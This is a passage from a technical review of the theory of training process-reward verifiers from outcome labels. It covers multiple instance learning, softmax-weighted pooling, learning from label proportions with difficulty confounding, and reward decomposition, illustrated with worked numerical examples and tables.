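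A learner that only has to label bags has a much easier task. Sabato and Tishby show that, for any class of instance classifiers, the number of labelled bags needed to learn to classify bags grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest bag. Their bound does not require the instances in a bag to be independent, and it covers other rules for combining instance labels besides the standard assumption. This suggests that longer traces need not make it much harder for a verifier to predict whether an answer is right. Sabato and Tishby do not try to classify instances, and they use their counterexample to explain why that is impossible in general.

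Many practical algorithms nevertheless fit an instance classifier by minimising its errors on bags, then use it to label instances. Doran and Ray warn that it is unclear whether such a classifier will label instances successfully. Training an outcome-supervised PRM through a pooled score takes the same approach.

### Pooling rules

Neural networks for multiple instance learning usually compute features for every instance, combine them into a bag score using a pooling rule, and train on the bag label. The pooling rule determines what the network can learn about individual instances from the bag label. In the formulas below, *zₜ* stands for the features of instance *t*, *g* for the classifier that turns features into a score, and *aₜ* for an attention weight, which a separate part of the network computes to set how much instance *t* counts.

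| Pooling rule | Bag score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | max *g*(*zₜ*) | Score each instance and take the highest score |
| Mean | average of *g*(*zₜ*) | Score each instance and average the scores |
| Embedding | *g*(average of *zₜ*) | Average the features and score the result once |
| Attention | *g*(Σ *aₜzₜ*) | Take a weighted sum of the features and score it once |
| Additive | Σ *g*(*aₜzₜ*) | Weight each instance's features, score them and add |
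| Conjunctive | Σ *aₜg*(*zₜ*) | Score each instance and add the weighted scores |

Attention pooling became popular partly because its weights appeared to show which instances mattered. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) proposed it in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* after noting that earlier methods classified instances inaccurately and often gave conflicting results for them. But during training, the classifier scores only a weighted average of the instances' features, so training doesn't ensure that its score for a single instance is meaningful.

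Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, compare these rules theoretically. Their main requirement is that the prediction for an instance use only that instance's features. They conclude that max and mean pooling can learn instance labels when instances are independent, but that embedding, attention and additive pooling cannot. When instances depend on one another, they conclude that only conjunctive pooling can learn instance labels.

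Their experiments, on synthetic bags built from images of handwritten digits, show that a method can classify bags well and instances poorly. TransMIL, an attention-based method, had an F1 score of 0.85 on bags and 0.22 on instances. It ranked instances barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Conjunctive pooling had a slightly lower F1 score on bags, 0.79, but a much higher one on instances, 0.64.

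The favourable theorem about conjunctive pooling can't be as general as it sounds. For example, if spoons and forks always appear together, two different labellings produce the same data, and no pooling rule can determine which is correct. The proof also assumes that learning has already succeeded, which is the hard part. The measured gaps between bag-level and instance-level results are more convincing than the theorem.

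Conjunctive pooling also has a weakness on traces. The last prefix is enough to determine the outcome label, so the network can put nearly all its attention there, and the scores of earlier prefixes then hardly affect the loss. Jia and colleagues raise this objection to attention-based methods in general.

Max pooling follows the standard assumption most directly, but it has the same weakness, because one high score anywhere in a wrong trace is enough to fit the label. When Jia and colleagues tried it, their verifier gave scores near zero at all early positions and a high score only at the end.

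### Softmax-weighted pooling

Jia and colleagues replace the maximum with a softened version. If *pₜ* is the verifier's estimate of the probability that prefix *t* contains an error, the score for a trace of *T* steps is

*P* = Σₜ *wₜpₜ*, where *wₜ* = exp(*pₜ*/α) / Σⱼ exp(*pⱼ*/α).

A prefix with a higher error score gets a greater weight, and the temperature α sets how much greater. The rule approaches max pooling as α approaches zero and a plain average as α grows. At any temperature in between, every prefix has some weight. The weights are computed directly from the scores, so the network has no separate attention mechanism that could single out the last prefix.

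The training loss is −log *P* for a wrong trace and −log(1 − *P*) for a correct one. If a wrong trace has ten prefixes and the seventh is the first to contain an error, the true labelling gives the first six a score of 0 and the last four a score of 1. At α = 0.2, a prefix with score 1 has exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of one with score 0. The trace score *P* is therefore 4 × 148.4 / (4 × 148.4 + 6) = 0.990, and the loss is 0.010. The table compares this labelling with two wrong ones.

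| Labelling of the wrong trace | Loss, max pooling | Loss, α = 0.2 | Loss, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True: flag prefixes 7 to 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| Flag only the last prefix | 0 | 0.059 | 1.46 |
| Flag all ten prefixes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under max pooling, all three labellings fit the trace perfectly. Softmax weighting does better because it penalises a verifier that flags only at the end. But it never penalises flagging too early on a wrong trace, and at either temperature the lowest loss comes from flagging every step.

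Only correct traces penalize a verifier for flagging valid prefixes. Suppose that a set of ten-step traces share the same first six prefixes, all valid, and that some reach the right answer while others don't. Flagging those six prefixes adds 5.41 to the loss on each correct trace at α = 0.2 and 1.62 at α = 1. It reduces the loss on each wrong trace by 0.010 and 0.44, respectively. At α = 0.2, flagging them therefore reduces the total loss only if there are more than about 540 wrong traces for every correct one. At α = 1, fewer than four are enough, so the true labelling has a higher total loss than this alternative whenever the success probability of the shared prefixes is below about 21%.

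### The two consistency theorems

Jia and colleagues' theorems depend on a condition they call the M-assumption. It requires a constant *M* such that, for any set of valid prefixes that occurs in the data, a trace containing at least one of them is at most *M* times as likely to be wrong as correct.

For a single valid prefix with success probability *s*, the ratio is (1 − *s*)/*s*, if traces count as wrong exactly when their answers are. Requiring (1 − *s*)/*s* ≤ *M* is the same as requiring

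*s* ≥ 1/(1 + *M*).

With *M* = 9, every valid prefix must lead to a correct answer at least 10% of the time, and with *M* = 99, at least 1% of the time. This is essentially Doran and Ray's condition, with γ = 1/(1 + *M*). Where individual prefixes have positive probability, the condition holds for sets of prefixes if it holds for each single prefix. This is because traces form a tree, so the traces that pass through a set of prefixes divide into separate branches. If the ratio is at most *M* on each branch, it is at most *M* overall.

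The assumption requires one constant *M* to cover every valid prefix in the data, though Jia and colleagues call it mild. A problem the model never solves violates the assumption for any *M*, because even a correct first step on that problem has zero probability of success.

The first theorem is that, under the standard assumption, the M-assumption and a limit on trace length, the true labelling is the only minimiser of the expected loss for small enough α, ignoring sets of prefixes that occur with probability zero. The proof takes any labelling that minimises the loss and corrects it in two stages.

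The first stage deals with flawed prefixes that score below 1. Raising such a score to 1 raises the trace score at any temperature. Flawed prefixes occur only in wrong traces, where a higher trace score lowers the loss, so a labelling that misses an error cannot minimise it.

The second stage lowers the score of every valid prefix above 0 to 0. This reduces the loss on correct traces but may increase it on wrong ones. The increase is tiny if α is small enough, because the flawed prefixes then dominate the score of a wrong trace. The M-assumption limits how many wrong traces there can be for each correct one, so the reduction outweighs the increase.

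The second theorem covers verifiers that come close to the minimum expected loss without reaching it. If the expected loss of a sequence of verifiers approaches that minimum, then for any fixed margin, the probability that a trace contains a prefix whose score is wrong by at least that margin goes to zero.

These results are stronger than those the earlier theory provides for prefixes. They hold for arbitrary dependence between instances, including nesting, and apply to a loss that developers can use in practice to train a network. They also give a precise sense in which training on outcome labels can target validity rather than success probability.

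### How small the temperature must be

The theorems state that a suitable temperature exists, and the proof gives sufficient conditions for it. For traces of at most ten steps, these conditions require α to be below about 0.24, however favourable the data are. Jia and colleagues use α = 1 in their main runs, which is well outside this range, so the theorems do not apply to those runs.

Harder problems require a lower temperature. The middle column below follows from the conditions in the proof. The last column gives the difference in loss, on the ten-prefix trace above, between flagging only the last prefix and flagging the four that should be flagged.

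| Lowest success probability of a valid prefix | Highest α the proof allows | Extra loss for flagging only the last prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.023 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

At low temperatures, softmax weighting is almost the same as max pooling and has almost the same weakness. In the last row, the true labelling is still the unique minimiser, but its advantage over a verifier that reacts only to the end of the trace is far smaller than the rounding error in ordinary training arithmetic, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

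The proof is conservative because its conditions must cover every possible distribution of traces. In the earlier example, the true labelling at α = 0.2 withstood hundreds of wrong traces for each correct one, whereas the proof covers fewer than two. So a moderate temperature may work in many cases that the theorem does not cover. Jia and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that a high temperature puts valid prefixes at risk, while a very low one gives all but one of the flawed prefixes too little influence on training.

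### From the minimum to a trained verifier

Gradient descent may not find the minimum even when the minimum is the true labelling. Suppose that, at α = 0.2, training has reached a verifier that flags only the last prefix of the ten-prefix trace. The trace score is 0.943. Raising the score of prefix 7 from 0 to 0.1 moves it towards its true label, but the trace score falls to 0.940 and the loss rises. This happens because prefix 7 gains weight as its score rises, and while that score is low, the extra weight pulls the average down. The loss drops below its starting value only when the score of prefix 7 passes about 0.93. Gradient descent takes small steps, so on this trace it would push the score back to 0.

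Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the weights as constants when they compute each update. Every prefix score on a wrong trace then rises, though by different amounts. This method changes the path of training but not the loss function or its minimum, and they acknowledge that their theorems do not show that training reaches the minimum.

As a side effect, the modified update also raises the scores of valid prefixes in wrong traces. In the earlier example with six valid prefixes, if correct traces have the same length and training starts from the true labelling, wrong traces push these scores up more than correct traces push them down only when the success probability is below a threshold. This threshold is about 2% at α = 0.2 and about 48% at α = 1. Below it, training raises the scores of valid prefixes above zero, though not necessarily far enough for the verifier to flag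 them. At the higher temperature, the scores therefore depend partly on success probability, which the method is supposed to replace.

The true labelling no longer minimises the loss if there is any positive probability that a trace is flawed from its first step but reaches the right answer. The true labelling gives every prefix of such a trace a score of 1, so the trace score is also 1, but the outcome label is 0 and the loss is infinite. The best available scores for flawed prefixes then fall below 1, and whether they stay above the cut-off depends on how often flawed traces succeed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the standard assumption fails in these cases, and they leave it to future work to add methods for noisy labels to the framework.

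The most important gap between the theorems and practice is probably that long prefixes rarely repeat. The M-assumption concerns the distribution the traces come from, but a valid prefix with a 50% chance of success under that distribution may occur only once in the training set, in a trace that happened to fail. In the training data, it then looks just like the negative instances in the hard case of Auer, Long and Srinivasan. No correct trace contains it, and flagging it lowers the training loss.

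Such a prefix can get a low error score only if the network treats it like valid prefixes from other, correct traces. If the network groups prefixes by whether each step follows from the last, correct arithmetic in one trace helps to lower the error score of correct arithmetic in another, and thousands of different traces can stand in for repeated samples of the same one. But the network could also group prefixes by the difficulty of the problem or by hesitant wording, and a valid prefix on a hard problem would then get a high error score like the others in its group. The theorems do not determine which grouping a network adopts, because they allow a verifier to give any score to any prefix and assume that it knows the expected loss exactly.

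## Theory: learning from label proportions

In learning from label proportions, the label on a bag shows how many of its instances are positive. Online advertising has made this setting practically important. To protect privacy, some browsers reveal how many clicks in a group led to a purchase but not which ones, while advertisers want to predict the result of each click.

For traces, the corresponding label would be a count of errors. In the pencil trace, two of the four prefixes are flawed. Every prefix after the first flawed one is also flawed, so the first error must be at step 3. A count of flawed prefixes therefore determines all the step labels. The problem is harder if the instances are single steps, each positive only if it introduces a new mistake. The pencil trace then has the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, and a share of 25% is not enough to identify the wrong step.

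The share in a bag of *k* instances can take *k* + 1 values, but the one-bit label shows only whether it is above zero. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the one-bit label as strictly weaker supervision. The difference is small when errors are rare. If each of five independent steps has a 10% chance of being wrong, the count carries 1.31 bits of information on average and the one-bit label 0.98. About 80% of the traces with an error have only one, and for those the count adds only the information that there are no other errors.

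### The correction for independent steps

Let *a* be the share of faulty steps in a trace of *k* steps. As before, *p* is the overall error rate and η(*x*) the probability that a step with features *x* is faulty. If the steps are independent draws from one population, a trace containing *x* has on average

E[*ka* | *x*] = η(*x*) + (*k* − 1)*p*

errors, because the other *k* − 1 steps each contribute *p*. Subtracting their contribution leaves

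*ka* − (*k* − 1)*p* = *k*(*a* − *p*) + *p*,

which is an unbiased estimate of the step's own label. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, derive this correction and show how to use it with any loss function. They weight the loss for a positive label by the estimate and the loss for a negative label by one minus the estimate.

With *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.1, the estimate for each step is the number of errors in the trace minus 0.4. Every step gets −0.4 in a trace with no errors, 0.6 in a trace with one and 1.6 in a trace with two. These numbers are not probabilities, and they are the same for all steps in a trace. They become informative when averaged over many traces that contain a similar step. The other four steps contribute 0.4 errors on average, so the estimates for that step average 0 if it is always sound and 1 if it is always faulty.

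The estimates are noisy, with a variance of *kp*(1 − *p*). This is 0.45 for five-step traces and 4.5 for fifty-step traces, compared with 0.09 for a direct label. If a certain kind of step is wrong 10% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes 36 directly labelled examples of the step, 180 examples from five-step traces, or 1,800 from fifty-step traces. However, a longer trace gives the step more chances to appear, so the number of five-step traces needed to collect 180 examples is about the same as the number of single labelled steps needed to collect 36.

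This is also the best general rate. The guarantee in the 2023 paper required about *k* times as many bags as labelled examples. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) removed this factor for squared error and proved that no method can do better on some problems. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) extended the improvement to other losses, including the logarithmic loss. In these results, a bag with its share is worth roughly one labelled instance, however large the bag is.

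All three papers assume that bags form at random, and researchers usually test such methods on random bags too. *LLP-Bench* (Brahmbhatt, Pokala and colleagues, 2023) notes that experiments on images build bags by random sampling. The steps of a trace are not a random sample, because they all belong to one attempt at one problem.

### Problem difficulty as a confounder

Without independence, the other steps no longer contribute *p* each. If *yⱼ* is the label of step *j*, the average estimate for a step with features *x* is

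η(*x*) + Σⱼ (E[*yⱼ* | *x*] − *p*),

where the sum runs over the other *k* − 1 steps. The second term is a bias. It is positive if the step tends to appear alongside more errors than usual, whether or not it has anything to do with them.

Suppose 80% of problems are easy, with an error rate of 2% per step, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 42% per step. The overall rate is still 10%. Every trace has five steps, and within each group, steps go wrong independently. The table shows the average estimate for four kinds of step, each of which occurs only in easy problems or only in hard ones.

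| Step | True label | Average errors in the other four steps | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, easy problems | 0 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| Faulty, easy problems | 1 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Sound, hard problems | 0 | 1.68 | 1.28 |
| Faulty, hard problems | 1 | 1.68 | 2.28 |

A sound step typical of hard problems gets a worse score than a real mistake on an easy one. More data makes the averages more precise but leaves the bias unchanged. Squared error is lowest when a verifier predicts exactly these averages, so training favours the shortcut of scoring hard-looking steps as faulty. A better optimiser would reach this shortcut more reliably.

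Outcome labels produce the same kind of confounding. If any error makes the final answer wrong, the sound step on an easy problem leads to a right answer 92% of the time (0.98⁴), while the sound step on a hard problem does so only 11% of the time (0.58⁴). An ideal ORM gives the two steps these same scores.

Political scientists have long studied this bias as the ecological fallacy, which means drawing wrong conclusions about individuals from data on groups. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 US presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, where his support among white voters was higher. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him, but the county results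 alone could suggest that Black voters favoured him. Similarly, a sound step on a hard problem can be wrongly blamed for errors that come from other steps.

Kuriwaki and McCartan show that group averages are identifiable if, after controlling for observed covariates, a group's expected outcome does not depend on how common the group is in an area. They write that every method of ecological inference is inconsistent when this condition fails. All the methods they tested on data sets where the truth was known tended to overestimate racial polarisation in voting. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) also stresses covariates measured at the group level.

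For traces, the obvious covariate is the problem. With many traces of the same problem, the correction can use that problem's error rate instead of the overall one. For the hard problems above, this means subtracting 4 × 0.42 = 1.68 from the count, which lowers the sound step's average estimate from 1.28 to 0. The same idea helps with outcome labels, where one can compare a prefix's success rate with the average for its problem.

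This removes the bias due to difficulty but not all dependence. Two attempts at the same geometry problem may take different routes, and a correct choice of coordinates may lead to long algebra in which the model often makes mistakes. Those mistakes then count against the choice of coordinates, even when all the traces are on the same problem.

The estimate can still be useful if the direction of the remaining bias is known. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives bounds from assumptions about the signs of such associations. For example, if a kind of step occurs mainly in traces with many other errors, its average estimate is too high, so it is an upper bound on the step's error rate. An average of 0.2 would mean that such steps are wrong at most 20% of the time.

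### Estimating the average faulty step

Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, take a different approach, which estimates the average features of each class without labelling any instance. One of their examples is a spam folder that contains only spam and an inbox that is 10% spam. Suppose that the word "free" appears in 60% of the messages in the spam folder and 15% of those in the inbox. If *s* is the share of legitimate messages with the word, then

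0.15 = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9*s*,

so *s* is 0.1. With more features, the same calculation gives the average spam message and the average legitimate one. For models such as logistic regression, the labels affect the fit only through these averages, so they are enough to train a classifier.

The bags must have different proportions, or the equations have no unique solution. Differences in difficulty would help, because bags from hard problems contain more errors than bags from easy ones. But the method also relies on an assumption that Quadrianto and colleagues call crucial, that the features of an instance do not depend on its bag once its label is known. For example, spam in the inbox must have the same distribution of features as spam in the spam folder.

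Steps probably violate this assumption badly. Suppose that splitting into cases is equally common among sound and faulty steps on problems of the same difficulty, at 5% of steps on easy problems and 41% on hard ones. With the error rates of 2% and 42% from before, the two equations are

0.05 = 0.02*f* + 0.98*s* and 0.41 = 0.42*f* + 0.58*s*,

where *f* and *s* are the shares of faulty and sound steps that split into cases. The solution is *f* = 0.93 and *s* = 0.03. The method would conclude that splitting into cases is an almost certain sign of error, although on any given problem it has no connection with errors at all.

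### Whether matching the proportions is enough

A learner can also look for an instance classifier whose predictions match the observed share of positives in each bag. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) examines when this gives the right instance labels. Predicting the shares is fairly easy, as it is for one-bit labels. But if every bag is half positive, a classifier can match every share exactly and still get every instance wrong.

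They prove that this cannot happen when bags are nearly pure. If at most a fraction *r* of a bag's instances differ from the majority, a classifier that matches the bag's label proportions exactly will label at least a fraction 1 − 2*r* of the instances correctly. Traces with few errors are nearly pure, but the theorem does not guarantee that a verifier can find those errors. For a twenty-step trace with one error, it guarantees 90% accuracy. A verifier that flags the wrong step and misses the real error reaches 90%, because it labels 18 of the 20 steps correctly, and a verifier that never flags anything reaches 95%.

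Yu and colleagues have a stronger result for the case where each bag's instances are drawn independently from that bag's own population, such as voters sampled from one town. The classifier must also predict the right overall share of positives in each population. This sampling assumption would allow some problems to be harder than others, but errors at different steps within a trace would still have to be independent.

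Their experiments include groups that did not form at random. They predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using only the share of high earners in each group. The error rate was 18.2% when they grouped people by occupation and 24.0% when they grouped them by race, compared with 24.3% for a baseline that gave everyone in a group the majority label. They attribute the weak result for race to the groups being too similar to one another. So proportions can be informative when groups aren't random, but how much they help depends on the grouping.

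Kobayashi, Mukuta and Harada (2022), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Instance-wise Consistency*, do not use the overall rate *p*. They assume only that each label depends on its own instance's features and is independent of the other labels once the features are known. This assumption is mild for steps, because if the features include the problem and all earlier steps, they already determine whether the step is faulty.

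Their method divides the blame for a bag's positives according to the classifier's current predictions. Suppose that a trace has two steps and one error, and that the verifier currently gives the first step a 30% chance of being faulty and the second a 10% chance. The probability that the first is the faulty one is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

The next update therefore treats the first step as 79% likely to be faulty. On hard problems, a failed solution need not lower a sound step's score if the verifier already rates the neighbouring steps as likely to be faulty. The bias from difficulty thus comes from methods that give every step a target based on the whole bag, such as the simple correction or ordinary ORM training. Methods that model how the steps jointly produce the label can avoid it.

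But such methods need reasonable predictions to start from. Kobayashi and colleagues' guarantee assumes the true instance probabilities are known, while in practice they have to be estimated by the classifier being trained. In the earlier example of the radian conversion and the wrong area formula, the count shows only that one of the two is faulty, so training may reinforce the verifier's initial prediction about which one it is, whether or not that prediction is correct.

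A count of the errors in each trace also doesn't always stop a verifier from flagging only the last step of a flawed trace, because the count is the same as the one-bit label when no trace has more than one error.

### Computational hardness

Even when proportions contain enough information, a learner may not be able to use it efficiently. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) studies a learner that receives a single bag and its share of positives. The learner must choose a rule, from a given class, that correctly predicts the share of positives in new data. Fish and Reyzin prove that this can be harder than learning from individual labels.

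One of Fish and Reyzin's examples is a rule that flags an instance if it has at least one feature from some list. With individual labels, the learner can start with all the features and cross out any that appear in a negative instance. If it knows only the share of positive instances, it has to find a list that flags exactly the right number of instances, without knowing which ones. They show that this covering problem is NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient algorithm.

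Their learner does not have to label instances correctly, and a rule outside the class can predict the share without learning anything about the instances. For example, if 10% of steps are faulty, flagging each step at random with probability 10% is enough. The problem is hard because the learner must find a rule in the class.

Many small bags do not always help. *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* considers bags of at most two instances whose label shares fit a rule of the same "at least one feature" type. Even then, it is NP-hard to find a combination of a fixed number of such rules that matches any constant fraction of the bags. An efficient algorithm can, however, match two-fifths of the bags with a linear threshold, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. These are worst-case results about particular classes of rule, so they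 are weak evidence about neural networks trained on ordinary mathematics. Confounding by difficulty seems the more serious obstacle, because it would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### Error counts, partial credit and final answers

A wrong final answer does not show how many steps are faulty, so a final-answer label does not give the proportion of sound steps. A model's pass rate on a problem gives only the proportion of traces that succeed. The positive results therefore apply to reasoning only if someone supplies error counts or something similar.

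Human graders could supply the error counts, but this would probably save little work. A person who has counted the errors in a solution has usually found them and could mark their positions with almost no extra effort. In advertising, privacy rules hide the individual labels, but few collections of mathematical solutions have counts without positions. Old exam scripts for which only the total mark survives might be an exception.

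Partial credit would work in place of a count if graders deduct marks step by step. The derivation of the correction assumes only that the bag's total is a sum over its instances. With marks, the correction would therefore estimate the average deduction for each kind of step, with the same bias when steps are dependent. A final-answer label is not such a sum, because once one error has made the answer wrong, a second usually doesn't change the label.

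## Theory: step rewards from total rewards

Reinforcement learning has the most optimistic theory of outcome labels, partly because its goal is easier. The learner only has to find a good policy (a rule for choosing the next step), not identify the wrong steps. For a language model that writes solutions, the policy is the model itself.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that total rewards are nearly as useful for this goal as step rewards. In the paper's setting, an agent passes through *H* states and takes one action in each. Each state-action pair has a fixed reward that the learner never sees. The learner gets *n* trajectories from an earlier policy, each with only its total reward. For written reasoning, a trajectory is a trace, an action is the next step, and the total is the outcome label.

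The method is ordinary least squares. From a class of candidate reward functions, the learner chooses the function *r* that minimises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − *Rᵢ* )²,

where *Rᵢ* is the total for trajectory *i* and the inner sum runs over its states *sₜ* and actions *aₜ*. The learner fits *r* on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and then runs any algorithm that expects step rewards.

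Let *J*(π) be the true expected total of a policy π, and *Ĵ*(π) its expected total under the fitted rewards. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

|*Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π)| ≤ *c* *H*^(3/2) √( *C*(π) log(*N*/δ) / *n* ),

where *c* is a constant and *N* is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient *C*(π) compares π with the policy that produced the data. It is the largest factor by which π is more likely to reach some state and take some action there. If π does something that the data policy never does, *C*(π) is infinite and the bound says nothing.

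Under this bound, the required *n* grows with *H*³, so traces four times as long need 64 times as many examples for the same accuracy. Algorithms that see every step reward also need data in proportion to coverage, so having only totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the length. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any performance gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use rather than from missing information in the totals.

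The coverage condition must hold for every policy the algorithm might choose, since errors in the fitted rewards could make a poorly covered policy look good. A second version of the method avoids this by judging each policy under the least favourable model that still fits the data, so the data need to cover only the best policy.

### Why the errors cannot cancel by accident

The theorem is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards can offset one another. A reward that is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another gives the right total. If a new policy took the first step without the second, its estimated value would be wrong.

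The proof rules this out using what happens before and after a given state. Suppose the data policy reaches one state by two routes and leaves it by two others. The fitted rewards are 0.3 too high along one route in and 0.3 too low along the other, and the same is true of the routes out. The theory assumes that what follows a state depends only on that state, not on how the agent got there, so all four combinations of routes occur in the data. Their total errors are 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.6, and the least-squares loss penalises the two that are not zero. The errors would always cancel only if each route in led only to the route out with the opposite error.

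So at any state the data policy visits often, all routes into it must have nearly the same error, and all routes out must have nearly the opposite error. A new policy can recombine these routes and the errors will still nearly cancel. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the coverage coefficient limits how much more often the new policy can visit them. Together, these facts imply the paper's change of trajectory measure lemma, which bounds the mean squared error of the totals under the new policy by about *H*³*C*(π) times the error under the data policy, ignoring constants and logarithms.

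This argument does not rule out one kind of error in the step rewards. If the rewards are 0.3 too high on every step into a state and 0.3 too low on every step out of it, the total is still right for every policy. The theorem allows such errors because they do not affect the choice of policy.

### Equal totals, different step rewards

The pencil problem shows how much freedom this leaves. The table gives three ways of assigning step rewards to the original trace, which goes wrong at step 3, and to a corrected version. In the last row, the assumed probability of success is 0.8 after step 1, 0.9 after step 2, 0.95 after a correct step 3 and 0 after the incorrect step 3.

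| Assignment | Wrong trace (total 0) | Corrected trace (total 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only for the final answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| One point at the start, lost at the first error | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Change in success probability | 0.8, 0.1, −0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |

All three assignments fit the outcome labels perfectly, and the same policies score well under each. Only the second is designed to locate the error. The third happens to reveal it here because the success probability falls so far, and the first doesn't show where it is.

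The assignments differ by what reinforcement learning researchers call a potential, a number Φ attached to each prefix. If *xₜ* is the prefix that ends at step *t*, the new reward for that step is

*r*′ₜ = *rₜ* + Φ(*xₜ*) − Φ(*xₜ₋₁*).

Over a whole trace, the added terms cancel except for the first and last, so the total stays the same if Φ is zero for the bare problem and for every finished trace. Adding these terms to the first row of the table gives the second row if Φ is 1 for valid unfinished prefixes and 0 for flawed ones, and the third row if Φ is the success probability. Reward shaping, for which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie cite Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), adds such terms to give a learner earlier feedback without changing which policy is best.

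Step validity is therefore one of infinitely many potentials, and a least-squares fit to the totals cannot single it out. Only the choice of candidate reward functions could favour it. The consistency theorems in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoid this problem because error scores are never negative, so a later score cannot offset a high score on a correct trace.

Forbidding negative rewards does not help. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume that the true step rewards lie between 0 and 1, which excludes the last two rows of the table. But if no reward is negative and a wrong trace totals 0, every step in that trace must have a reward of 0, even the sound ones. Those steps also get 0 in correct traces. A step can therefore have a positive reward only if every trace containing it is correct, which is a much stronger property than being sound.

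### When the state is the whole text

A language model's next step depends on everything written so far, so the natural state is the whole prefix. This makes good coverage much harder to achieve. Suppose each step offers a good and a bad option, and the data-generating model picks the good one 80% of the time while an improved model picks it 95% of the time. If the state recorded only the step number, the coverage coefficient would be 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, for traces of any length. But when the state is the full text, coverage depends on whole traces, and the improved model is 31 times as likely to make twenty good choices in a row and about 29 million times as likely to make a hundred.

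The proof has no advantage in this case, because each prefix can be reached in only one way and there are no different routes to recombine. A much simpler argument shows that the squared error grows by at most a factor of the largest ratio between the probabilities of whole traces. When that ratio equals the coverage coefficient, the lemma's bound is looser by a factor of *H*³. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on preferences between responses. They write that, at the level of tokens, coverage of states essentially reduces to coverage of trajectories. They expect larger benefits in areas such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same physical state.

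This undermines the evidence that outcome labels are enough, but it doesn't show that step labels would do better. Guarantees for learning from step rewards use the same coverage coefficient, so they also become useless for long texts. In practice, both kinds of training depend on the network treating different texts alike, which the coefficient does not measure.

Some mathematical work has short states. After step 2 of the pencil problem, the rest of the solution depends only on the fact that 42 pencils remain for 6 tables with 3 pencils each. A theory that merged all prefixes with this summary would have much better coverage. But someone could also reach the same summary through two mistakes that offset each other. The summary is enough to predict success but not to judge whether the prefix is valid, because that depends on how the earlier steps reached 42.

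Using the summary as the state also makes it harder to write the outcome as a sum of step rewards, which the theorem requires. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake, two mistakes subtract 2, although the outcome label can only drop from 1 to 0. A reward that penalizes only the first mistake must depend on whether an earlier one occurred, and the summary doesn't record that. With the full text as the state, any outcome can be written as such a sum, but coverage is poor. A reward for the final answer alone works with either kind of state but gives no information about the steps.

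### Advantages and Q-functions

Developers who can sample continuations can get step rewards from outcomes more directly. They choose a policy μ to continue from each point in a trace and measure how well it does. The Q-function of μ is the expected total reward after taking an action and then following μ. The advantage is the Q-function minus the expected total reward before the action. If a trace is rewarded only for its final answer, the Q-function is the probability of success after the step, and the advantage is how much the step changes that probability.

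Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a sound process reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest expected sum of advantages is also the best under the original reward. For written traces, the reason is the same cancellation as before. If *V*(*xₜ*) is the success probability of a prefix and *o* is the outcome label, the advantages along a trace add up to

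Σₜ [ *V*(*xₜ*) − *V*(*xₜ₋₁*) ] = *o* − *V*(*x*₀).

The last term depends only on the problem and on μ, not on what the model writes, so maximising the sum of advantages is the same as maximising the chance of a right answer.

Q-values do not cancel when they are summed over a trace, so their sum rewards a model for spending many steps in promising positions. If traces can vary in length, a model with a success probability of 0.9 could add ten steps that change nothing and increase its total reward by nine.

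The paper's counterexample shows that Q-values can mislead even when all traces have the same length. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, each with two steps. The first method always works if the solver carries out the second step properly, but μ always gets that step wrong. The second method works two-thirds of the time if carried out properly and half of the time when μ carries it out. When left to choose, μ picks the first method, so its success probability is 0.

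| Method, carried out properly | True success probability | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

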